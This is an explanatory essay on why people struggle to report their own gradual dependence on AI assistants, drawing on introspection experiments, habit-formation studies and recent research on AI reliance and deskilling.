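# Why users cannot report their own gradual dependence on AI assistants

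## What dependence on an assistant is and what a true report of it requires

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to draft text, write code, look things up and get advice, many of them daily, and over months or years a regular user can come to need the assistant for work they once did alone. Researchers who want to measure this dependence often begin by asking users. Whether users can answer accurately depends a good deal on the question, because "depending on an assistant" covers several things, some much easier to report than others.

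Take an office worker who writes her own emails and asks an assistant to polish them. Two years later she pastes in the message she received and asks the assistant what to say. She never decided to make this change. Each request differed only a little from the one before, and the emails were fine throughout.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) name the two ends of this path in *LLMs as Oracles*. An assistant in the Editor role revises a text that already contains what the user wants to communicate, while a Ghost-writer decides the content as well as the wording. Some people do use assistants as Ghost-writers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a cluster of users who repeatedly asked "what should I say" about romantic messages and used the reply with little or no change. Nobody has shown how common it is for users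 to move from Editor to Ghost-writer. Cheng and colleagues found no significant trend in writing and editing requests in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, though other kinds of delegation rose.

### Frequent use, reliance, dependence, habit and addiction

Reliance is how much a person uses an assistant and acts on what it produces, whereas frequent use is only a count of occasions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that reliance is behaviour, which an outsider can observe, while trust is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Their review also covers the usual way of judging reliance, in which people over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. This method works for a medical image or a sum, but it works badly for the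 office worker because there is rarely one correct email.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance without needing a correct answer. They record a person's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and software divides the session into steps. A language model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have taken alone. If the real session had n steps and the imagined one has m, the score is (m − n)/m, so a job that took 60 steps with the tool and would have taken 100 without it scores 0.4. To check the measure, they gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four hours for the same tasks, expecting the one-hour group to rely on AI more. The mean score was 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group.

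The comparison is with an *average* person, so two programmers can both score 0.4 even if one could have done the missing forty steps herself and the other would have been stuck at the first. They rely on the tool equally, but the second programmer depends on it more.

Dependence is how much worse a person would do, or how much less willing they would be to act, if they lost the assistant. The literature does not use the word consistently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to building a tool into one's routine because it is useful, which is mostly reliance as defined here. Sharma and colleagues come closer to the meaning used here. They had a model rate conversations for "reliance and dependency" on a scale that is not based on hours of use. Users at the lowest level function normally without access,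 while those at the highest cannot get through the day without it.

*Self-Efficacy in Habit Building* defines a habit as an automatic pattern of behaviour that a person learns by repetition in one context and that cues in that context later trigger. *Creatures of habit* adds that frequent behaviour is not necessarily habitual. An accountant who decides each Friday to have an assistant check a spreadsheet uses the assistant regularly but may not have a habit. A person can also have a habit without being dependent. Someone who opens the chat window whenever a blank email appears has a habit, but might still write good emails without the assistant.

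Addiction requires more than any of this. The definition in *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* (2025) requires that people lose control over a behaviour, continue it despite bad consequences, and suffer distress or disruption to their lives as a result. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* (2026) points out that, for behavioural addictions generally, the amount of use does not determine whether someone is addicted. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

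Heavy use can be sensible. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, observe that it may remain purposeful and controlled. Eleven of the programmers in the offloading study had moderate-to-high scores and still understood the code they had produced well, and five of them said they had used the tool for features they did not know how to build. For them, high reliance was partly a way of learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes the relevant distinction between interactions that replace a person's thinking and interactions that keep it going. Even a real loss of skill can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A limit on the amount of use would also be hard to justify. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which concerns AI companions, notes that someone would have to decide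 how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

So a report of heavy use, however accurate, does not tell a researcher whether the person depends on the assistant.

### Dependence as a gap

For any task that a person now does with an assistant, dependence at a given time can be written as a subtraction:

dependence = performance with the assistant − unaided performance

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates what people produce with AI from what they can do without it, before and after a period of use. Suppose an examiner marks the office worker's emails out of 100, both those written with AI and those written without it. Subtracting one score from the other gives the gap between the two.

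| | With the assistant | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Two years later, if the assistant has improved | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Two years later, if her skill has fallen | 80 | 55 | 25 |

The gap grows by 15 points in both histories, but they would feel very different to her, and neither would feel like growing dependence. In the first, she writes exactly as well as she did before, so examining herself could not reveal a difference. Day to day, she sees only better emails, and to notice the growing gap she needs to know something about the assistant. In the second, her own writing has got worse, but the assistant makes up for it, so the emails she sends are as good as ever. The true answer to whether she has got worse at writing is "no" in the first history and "yes" in the second. The true answer to whether she would now lose more by giving up the assistant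 is "yes" in both.

It is unsettled whether dependence grows more often because users lose skill or because assistants improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person working with AI is often more capable, while the field evidence that people become less capable without it is thin and contested. If that is right, a fair share of any growth in dependence may come from better assistants, which gives users the least to notice.

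The formula should apply only to tasks that the person does with the assistant. Otherwise someone who has never used one would count as dependent just because it would improve their results. The formula also leaves out willingness. A person might score 80 with or without help and still be unable to bring herself to send a draft until the assistant has approved it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, one of whom felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Performance and willingness can also decline together. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had practised fraction problems with AI solved fewer and skipped more than a control group after the researchers removed the AI.

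### Four things a person would need

To report truthfully that her dependence has grown, the office worker must first notice that she now asks for the content of an email, where she used to ask for better wording. This is harder if the asking has become automatic, but still possible. One programmer in Milton and colleagues' study had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it.

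She must also remember her baseline, meaning how she worked and how well she wrote at the start. Routine emails are hard to remember after two years. She may well still have the old ones, but few people would think to look at them before answering a survey.

She also has to judge both times by the same standard. Suppose a survey asks how much she relies on AI, from 1 to 5. In the first year she asks for help twice a week, thinks of that as moderate, and answers 3. Two years later she and her colleagues each ask ten times a day, so that now seems moderate and she answers 3 again. Both answers are honest, but they don't show the increase. Psychologists call this response shift, which is a change in what a person means by the points on a rating scale. It can also make a change appear where there was none.

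Finally, she must know how she would do without the assistant. She no longer works without it, so her evidence is her assisted work, which can be a poor guide. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game first with AI help and then without. Those who did better with help tended to do somewhat worse alone (a correlation of −0.307 among 97 people). The correlation is modest and comes from one game, but a player who expected a higher assisted score to mean a higher unaided one would have tended to guess wrong.

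A full report of growing dependence needs all four, unless the person is right by luck or by repeating what everyone says about AI. A partial report needs less. She could know that she uses the assistant more than she did and have no idea what would happen if it vanished. The claim that "users cannot report their dependence" is therefore too broad, because users might be able to report their increased use even if they can't report how they would manage without the assistant. Questionnaire scales of AI dependence often mix the two.

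### What the question asks, and why an answer may be wrong

Surveys tend to cover how much people use an assistant, how their use has changed, and why they use it. Milton and colleagues asked about all three. The 74 respondents who considered themselves dependent typically said they used chatbots several times a day and that their use had "increased a lot", while the others typically said several times a week and "increased a little". Those who considered themselves dependent also agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to make life easier.

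These answers require different abilities. A person needs only a fair memory of an ordinary recent week to say how much she uses an assistant. She also needs the baseline and a consistent standard to say how her use has changed. A report of *why* it changed is a claim about causes. She may have turned to the assistant because it saved time, because a colleague used it, or because the button was next to the text box. She might not be able to tell which by introspection, which means trying to observe her own mental states and processes directly.

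People can also give a wrong answer when they know the right one. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues note in *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025) that people may misreport sensitive attitudes and behaviour to seem more acceptable. AI use is sensitive in many classrooms and offices. In *Underreporting of AI use* (presented in 2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas point out that survey estimates of AI use in the same setting differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use, on the theory that people are franker about others. The students' estimates of their peers' use were about 30 points higher than their reports of their own. As KQED observed in reporting the study, the students may have been hiding their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both.

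Unwillingness to report dependence and inability to report it need different remedies. A promise of anonymity may get a student to admit what they are hiding, but it won't help the office worker who hasn't noticed that she stopped composing her own emails. She would also pass any test of sincerity. In practice the two problems can overlap. The Hechinger Report describes the bias Kale suspects as a wish to look good to others "(and to ourselves)", and a person who doesn't want to think of herself as needing help with an email has a reason not to examine her habits too closely.

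Evidence about dependence comes from self-reports, telemetry and tests without the assistant. A self-report is anything a person says about their own behaviour, abilities or states, whether in a survey, an interview or a diary. Telemetry is the record that software makes automatically, such as chat logs and accepted suggestions. It can preserve a baseline that the user has forgotten, but, as Fan points out, it shows assisted output and not what the person could do alone. Tests without the assistant directly measure the person's unaided performance, which is one of the two measurements needed to calculate the gap.

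## Experiments on what people can observe of their own minds

To report that she now asks the assistant for the content of her emails, the office worker has to observe what she is doing and, if she is asked for her reasons in a survey, why she does it. Psychologists were debating how well people can do this decades before AI assistants existed. Much of the debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson reviewed existing experiments and added several of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people work out what would plausibly cause a person to do it and give that as their reason. A woman who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody she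 strongly dislikes was there.

Her answer could well be right, since liking the guests is a common reason for enjoying a party. On this theory, people give the wrong reason mainly when they would never think of the real cause, or when a more obvious possible cause had no effect.

### Stockings and strings

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

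The shoppers may not have wanted to look foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson concede. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued more generally that the 1977 data do not hold up once demand characteristics are analysed. These are cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher expects. The worry is fair for a question as odd as whether a stocking seemed better because it lay on the right, but it has less force where admitting the influence would embarrass no one. In another of the 1977 experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. On average over eight such cues, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide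 was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Another objection is that shoppers could never have introspected the effect of position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) separates a decision process from its causes and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson themselves guessed that people worked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later items. If so, a shopper might know that she looked at each pair and settled on the last, without knowing that a different order would have led her to a different pair. Her introspection would have succeeded, but her report would not help much in a survey that asks *why*, because the researcher usually wants the cause.

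Nisbett and Wilson retell an older experiment, Norman Maier's two-string problem from 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and people had to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and set a cord moving, as if by chance, and they typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, they said it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

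Some of that third may have been guessing too. Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, before he showed them the useful hint, the moving cord. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. An AI user who says the assistant influenced her is therefore not automatically more believable than one who says it didn't.

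### Do people know more than an onlooker?

If people explain their own behaviour using shared theories about behaviour, an outsider should be able to guess their explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgment. Outsiders saw only one-line descriptions instead of the file, and guessed how each fact would affect each judgment. Nisbett and Bellows measured the actual effects by comparing the judgments of readers who had different versions of the file.

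| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good credentials are supposed to count. The readers knew almost nothing about the other qualities, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore set a strict standard, under which a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone given only a general description of the situation.

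Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected to the statistics, reanalysed the Bellows data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it. Adair and Spinner added that agreement between participants and outsiders is a confounded test of access. Two people can agree about the colour of a fire engine, for example, when one has looked at it and the other has guessed. Each correlation also rests on only five facts. Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

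### Choice blindness

The stocking experiment shows an influence on a group of shoppers, but it cannot identify which of them gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

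Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those they identified in interviews afterwards, the total was at most 26%. Participants with unlimited time for each choice noticed more switches, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Most people went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some explanations must have been invented, as when a person who had chosen a blonde gave dark hair as the reason. A few clearly came from the original choice, as when a person looking at a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of switched choices and real ones, so an interviewer can't assume that a confident, detailed answer is true. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent their ordinary explanations as well, but their result doesn't establish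 this, because true and invented accounts can sound the same.

Johansson and colleagues relied mainly on people speaking up when they noticed something. They acknowledge that a forced-choice question after each switch would probably have revealed more awareness, and that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if their task had been to look for them. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised this kind of objection in a 2014 critical review of claims about unconscious influences on decisions. The objection counts against the claim that people are *unable* to notice a mismatch. But nobody warns AI users to watch for changes in how they work, so what they notice unprompted is arguably the better guide to what they could tell a survey.

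Better questioning helps people detect many more switches. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment and let people take as long as they liked to choose. Under that condition, the original participants had detected 36% of switches. For two of the three switches, the researchers asked for reasons in the usual way and got similar results. For the other, they handed the photograph over face down. An interviewer then helped the person recall the moment of choosing, asking what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steering them away from general remarks and justifications. People then detected the switch in 80% of cases.

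Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes if someone guides them. A more modest explanation is that the interview strengthened the memory of the chosen face before the person saw the wrong one. Either way, people who failed to notice the switch under ordinary questioning may still have had the information. The technique would be hard to use in a large survey because it requires a trained interviewer and, in this experiment, began immediately after the choice.

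Some of what people monitor may be their own movements. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the reverse of choice blindness. People who got the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected it with very high confidence. A user may thus quickly notice that she clicked the wrong button but pay less attention to whether the text that came back was what she meant to say.

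### Why people exempt themselves

After the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues described a study with secret switches to the participants who had shown no sign of noticing any, and asked if they would have noticed. Of these participants, 84% thought they would. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson about a similar response in his own research. When he explained his theory to participants, they typically found it plausible and said that many others had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

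The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for the mistake that seems to lie behind such answers. When people assess themselves, they rely heavily on introspection and disregard their own behaviour. They trust other people's introspections less, even when they have detailed reports of them. So a person who looks inward for signs of bias and finds none concludes that she is unbiased, but does not conclude the same about colleagues who report finding none. This leads to the bias blind spot, the tendency of people to think they are less biased than everyone else.

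Pronin's work is about bias, so applying it to dependence is a guess, though a natural one. A user might sincerely agree that assistants make people dependent but exempt herself because she hasn't felt dependent. If so, researchers should be careful when they use questions about peers. Ling, Kale and Imas's students reported less AI use than they attributed to their peers, and they may have been hiding some of it. If they had been asked how much AI *influences* them, even students with nothing to hide would probably have rated their peers as more influenced.

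### What people report well

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) offers an explanation of why some reports are accurate and others are not. What people are attending to is in short-term memory, so they can put it into words while they work or immediately afterwards. If they are asked later, or about something they never attended to, they have to retrieve what they can from long-term memory and infer the rest. The most reliable method is therefore to have people think aloud during a task. Asking about a specific occasion straight afterwards can also work, but a general question at the end of a long session encourages them to theorise.

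Ericsson and Simon interpret many of the failures in the 1977 review differently. One experimenter, for example, had asked participants why they took more electric shock than average. Ericsson and Simon point out that people cannot answer from memory why they behaved differently from others in another condition, because they never made that comparison. They also note that Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they sense, how they evaluate things and what they plan. In Ericsson and Simon's model, short-term memory holds exactly this information, so the two papers disagree about less than their titles suggest.

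People can be very accurate when they report information they are paying attention to. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule for sorting each card and then placed it. People followed the rule they had stated in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Practice makes people's reports of their own thinking less complete. Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Dean and Martin in which people learned pairs of words more easily because an earlier list had supplied a linking word. Most people could report using at least one such link. One group went through the list ten more times after mastering it and reported links significantly less often, apparently because they now went directly from one word to the other. If asking an assistant works the same way, the office worker can report less about her thousandth request than she could about her tenth.

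*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence for accurate introspection. Across five studies, 1,144 people either made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, or tried to work out how someone else had made them. Each option came with a table of nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards, the people who had chosen said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, then calculated the correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights.

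The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists who heard about the home studies had predicted 0.44. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages in the two home studies were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which outside observers saw every choice a particular person had made and could earn a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers evidently knew something that the observers could not work out from the choices. Introspection is a plausible source of that knowledge, although the researchers acknowledge that memories of past choices might have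 contributed.

Participants could see the attributes in a table and had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. Even under these favourable conditions, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and participants' answers to questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate. Asking survey respondents how well they know themselves would therefore not identify the reliable ones.

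These results are more consistent with the stocking experiment than they first appear. The people choosing homes were trying to weigh size against location and could report how they did so, while the shoppers were not trying to weigh position. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people choose, then testing whether those people can report the change.

### Which questions an AI user can answer

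These experiments give no reason to doubt users' answers to "Did you use the assistant just now?", because the question concerns a recent action that they normally attended to. "What did you ask it for?" is also a reasonable question if it comes soon after the request, which is a reason to prefer brief questions during the working day to a year-end questionnaire.

The question "Why did you ask the assistant?" is harder to answer. If the office worker weighed the time she would save against the quality of the result, she may be able to say so, much as people could say that they had cared about the size of a home. If she asked because the button was next to the text box, or because a colleague does it, she would probably still say that it saves time, because that is a sensible reason for using an assistant. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people look for causes about as large as their effects.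 They cite insomniacs who blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room, and research on bystanders, who are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present but persistently deny that the others made any difference.

A survey designer could check how informative users' stated reasons for using AI assistants are by asking non-users to guess those reasons. If the guesses matched the users' answers, the survey would provide no evidence that users were drawing on private knowledge, although they might be.

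To answer "Did it change your view?", a user must compare her present opinion with an earlier one and identify the cause of any difference. Nisbett and Wilson review experiments in which people changed their opinions and then reported having held the new ones all along. A user's "no" is therefore weak evidence that an assistant had no influence.

The crucial question about dependence is "how would you manage without it?" Even Ericsson and Simon argue that people asked how they would have reacted in different circumstances cannot draw on a memory of their thinking, because the thinking never took place. The office worker has to estimate, which she might do well if the assistant was down last week and she had to write her own emails, but badly if she last wrote one alone two years ago.

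These experiments alone don't show that people cannot notice slow change. They concern single choices, or a series of choices in one session. The office worker might have described any one of her hundreds of requests accurately at the time. To notice the trend, she would have to remember her early requests and compare them with recent ones, and none of the experiments asked anyone to make such a comparison over months. Even Morris and colleagues, whose participants made 100 choices each, assumed in their models that a person weighed the attributes the same way throughout.

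## Studies of habit formation and of what people notice about habits

Some habit researchers have followed people for weeks or months while an action became automatic, so their work is more relevant to gradual change than single-session experiments are.

### How a situation comes to start an action

Automaticity is the degree to which a situation sets off an action without a deliberate decision. Suppose a programmer gets an error message she doesn't understand. The first time, she considers searching the web, asking a colleague or pasting the message into an assistant. She picks the assistant, and it solves the problem. The next time, she remembers that this worked and spends less time on the alternatives. *Habits—A Repeat Performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) describes the effect of many such repetitions as a gradual tuning of procedural memory, the memory system behind skilled actions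 that need little conscious control. Each repetition slightly strengthens the link between the situation and the response. Eventually the error message alone is enough to send her to the assistant, and searching the web or asking a colleague no longer comes to mind.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) write in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that people automatically repeat what has often brought them a reward in the same context. Someone who opens an assistant when facing a blank page usually gets a passable draft within seconds, so a blank page could well become a cue to open the assistant. She may develop this habit without ever thinking that she should use the assistant more.

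An action can be habitual even if only its start is automatic. Gardner and Tang (2013), in *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, give the example of a commuter who might board the bus out of habit but still have to think about where to sit. The programmer, too, may word her request carefully, read the answer closely, and remember doing both. But she skipped the decision whether to ask at all, and she would need to notice that to report that her way of working had changed.

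### How small each day's change is

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, recruited 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy action that they did not already do and linked it to a once-daily event. Some ate a piece of fruit with lunch, for example, and others ran for 15 minutes before dinner. Every day for 84 days, they tried to do the action and log on to a website, where they reported whether they had done it and rated their agreement with statements such as "I do without thinking". Seven of the statements gave an automaticity score from 0 to 42.

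For many people the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Lally and colleagues fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the plateau that the score approaches, b is the distance between the starting score and the plateau, and c determines how fast the person covers that distance. Among the people whose ratings fitted the curve well, the median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. Someone with these values starts at 35 − 30 = 5 and closes about 4.1% of the remaining gap each day, because 1 − e^(−0.042) is about 0.041.

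| Day | Automaticity score | Gain over the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 26.5 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 32.6 | 0.10 |

The smallest change a person can record on this scale is one point, and after the first week her score rises by less than that each day. From day 30 it takes about three days to gain a point, and from day 60 about thirteen. A person who compared today with yesterday would have almost nothing to report, even though her score rises from 5 to nearly 33 in two months.

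The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. People often quote 66 days as the time it takes to form a habit, but the figure describes only the 39 volunteers whose data fitted the curve well, out of 82 who provided enough data. Eight of the others showed no increase, and the software could not fit the curve for another 12. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days.

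The 66-day figure is not a reliable estimate for AI assistants. Asking an assistant for help is more complicated than drinking a glass of water, so the habit might take longer to form. The volunteers who chose exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, although the groups were too small to establish a difference. But an AI habit might also form faster, because the volunteers met their cue once a day, whereas a programmer may see ten error messages before lunch. Missing a day had little effect on the volunteers' scores, which fell by an average of 0.29 points and then recovered. If AI habits work the same way, occasionally writing an email without an assistant would do little to stop one from forming.

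The plateau also limits how much habit can explain. If the office worker's habit of opening the assistant for a blank email stops strengthening after a few months, something else must explain any growth in her dependence during the second year. The assistant may have improved, or her own writing may have got worse. She may also have formed new habits around other cues, such as an empty slide or an awkward message from a client, with each habit strengthening along its own curve.

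Lally and colleagues' volunteers produced these curves by reporting on themselves. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that people cannot report gradual change, since 39 of them reported it consistently enough to trace a smooth curve. But they had chosen the habit, were trying to form it, and answered questions about it every day. They may also have expected their scores to rise. Volunteers who answered more often did not have different curves, which is some reassurance that the questionnaire itself did not inflate the scores. It doesn't rule out an effect of expectations.

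### Asking people about what they do without thinking

Lally and colleagues took their statements from the Self-Report Habit Index, a 12-item questionnaire that Verplanken and Orbell, in *Reflections on past behavior* (2003), designed to measure repetition, automaticity and how much an action expresses a person's identity. One item is "I start doing before I realize I'm doing it". The index is paradoxical because people must report something that, by definition, they were not paying attention to. This problem could be worst for people with the strongest habits, because they have the least to remember.

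Falko Sniehotta and Justin Presseau criticised the index in 2012. They argued that habit is essentially automaticity, and that the index mixes it with repetition, which comes before it, and identity, which may come after. The accountant with the Friday spreadsheet could truthfully agree that he asks the assistant frequently and has done so for a long time, which would raise his habit score even if he had no habit. Gardner, Abraham and colleagues replied in *'The Habitual Use of the Self-report Habit Index'* (2012). They agreed that identity was unnecessary, but defended the repetition items for some purposes because repetition distinguishes habits from other automatic actions. They accepted that a scale of automaticity alone may be better for tracking how a habit forms.

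*Creatures of habit* reports that Sniehotta and Presseau also doubted that people observe their habits at all. They argued that a person who reports a habit is more likely to be inferring it from its consequences, which may not be noticeable.

One can accept this and still defend the questionnaire, because an inference can be correct. Gardner and Tang give the example of a smoker who can't remember lighting a cigarette, sees that it is lit, and concludes that he must have lit it automatically. He becomes aware of the action only on reflection. An AI user could reason the same way when she finds a chat window open and can't remember deciding to open it. She has less to go on if all she sees is a finished email in her sent folder, which looks the same whether she asked for help deliberately or automatically. Even a correct inference covers only one occasion, and to report that her habit has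 grown, she has to know that such occasions have become more common.

Gardner and Tang asked 20 students to think aloud as they answered 72 questions about snacking, commuting and drinking, using the index and a second habit measure. The researchers found problems in 150 of the 1,440 answers, or about 10%. In the most common kind, with 64 cases, a student took a question to mean something the researchers had not intended. For example, one item asks whether a person does something "without having to consciously remember", and a student thought this meant whether she would remember the drink afterwards. Only three students said they were unsure how to judge automaticity, but a student who misjudged it confidently would not have mentioned a problem. The students also had mostly weak or moderate habits.

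One misreading would be a particular problem in a survey about AI because it would hide the difference between habit and dependence. One student agreed that it would be hard not to commute by public transport, because that would mean finding another way to travel. An office worker might likewise agree that she would find it hard not to use an assistant, either out of habit, because she feels drawn to the chat window, or out of dependence, because she can no longer write the email herself. In *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012) tested a four-item version of the index that leaves this statement out. That version keeps the statements about acting automatically and without thinking, so people still have to infer what they failed to notice.

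*Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation* suggests that people may be unaware of automatic processes while they act but still aware that an action has become more automatic. It also acknowledges that researchers have not sufficiently tested whether habit questionnaires can track changes over time.

### What people think about during a habit

To learn what people notice, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. The first study covered 70 students for one day, and the second covered 209 students for two days. Wood and colleagues counted an action as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By this definition, habits made up 35% of the recorded actions in the first study and 43% in the second.

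In the first study, students were thinking about what they were doing 40% of the time during habits and 70% of the time during other actions. In the second, the figures were 44% and 60%. One student was driving while thinking about what they had to get done that day. Habits might simply be easier activities, so the researchers also made the comparison using only watching television and driving, which were habits for some students but not for others. Students were thinking about these activities 28% of the time when they were habitual and 49% of the time when they were not.

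The students thought more about complex activities, such as studying and conversation, than about simple ones, but they thought less about even the complex ones when they did them often and in the same place. Practice therefore seems to reduce attention to demanding activities as well as to simple ones like brushing one's teeth. The same may be true of using an assistant, which involves language and judgment.

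The students could identify their habits even though they paid them little attention. When they said at the end of the study which of their recorded actions were habits, they tended to pick the ones they did often, in stable settings and with little thought. But they rated other people and the situation as weaker influences on their habits than on their other actions, and their own preferences as slightly weaker. Wood and colleagues take this to mean that the students were unsure why they did these things. The researchers never observed the actions independently, so the frequencies are self-reports too. Still, if AI users resemble these students, their reports that they use an assistant often and without thinking are more credible than their explanations of why they use it, such as that it saves time.

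### Explaining a habit by a mood or a need

Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood tested such explanations in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022). They asked 112 American college students about their coffee drinking and also followed it as it happened in daily life. BusinessMirror's *To break unhealthy habits stop obsessing over willpower* (2022) reports that coffee drinkers estimated tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. Over a week of tracking, they were somewhat more likely to drink coffee when tired, but habit had an equally strong influence.

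Mazar and Wood found a similar gap in an online experiment on helping behaviour with 809 adults. Across the two studies, habit predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people emphasised the inner states when they explained their behaviour. They still did this when the researchers paid them for accuracy, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They made the same mistake when explaining other people's behaviour, which suggests that they were applying a general theory of why anyone acts, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

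*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people may underestimate the influence of habit because they often act out of habit without the conscious attention that planning often demands. When they act on a plan, they know it. The programmer who opens an assistant at every error message may therefore say that she did it because she was stuck. She probably was stuck, just as the coffee drinkers were sometimes tired, but she might have opened it even if she weren't, including for errors she could have fixed in a minute.

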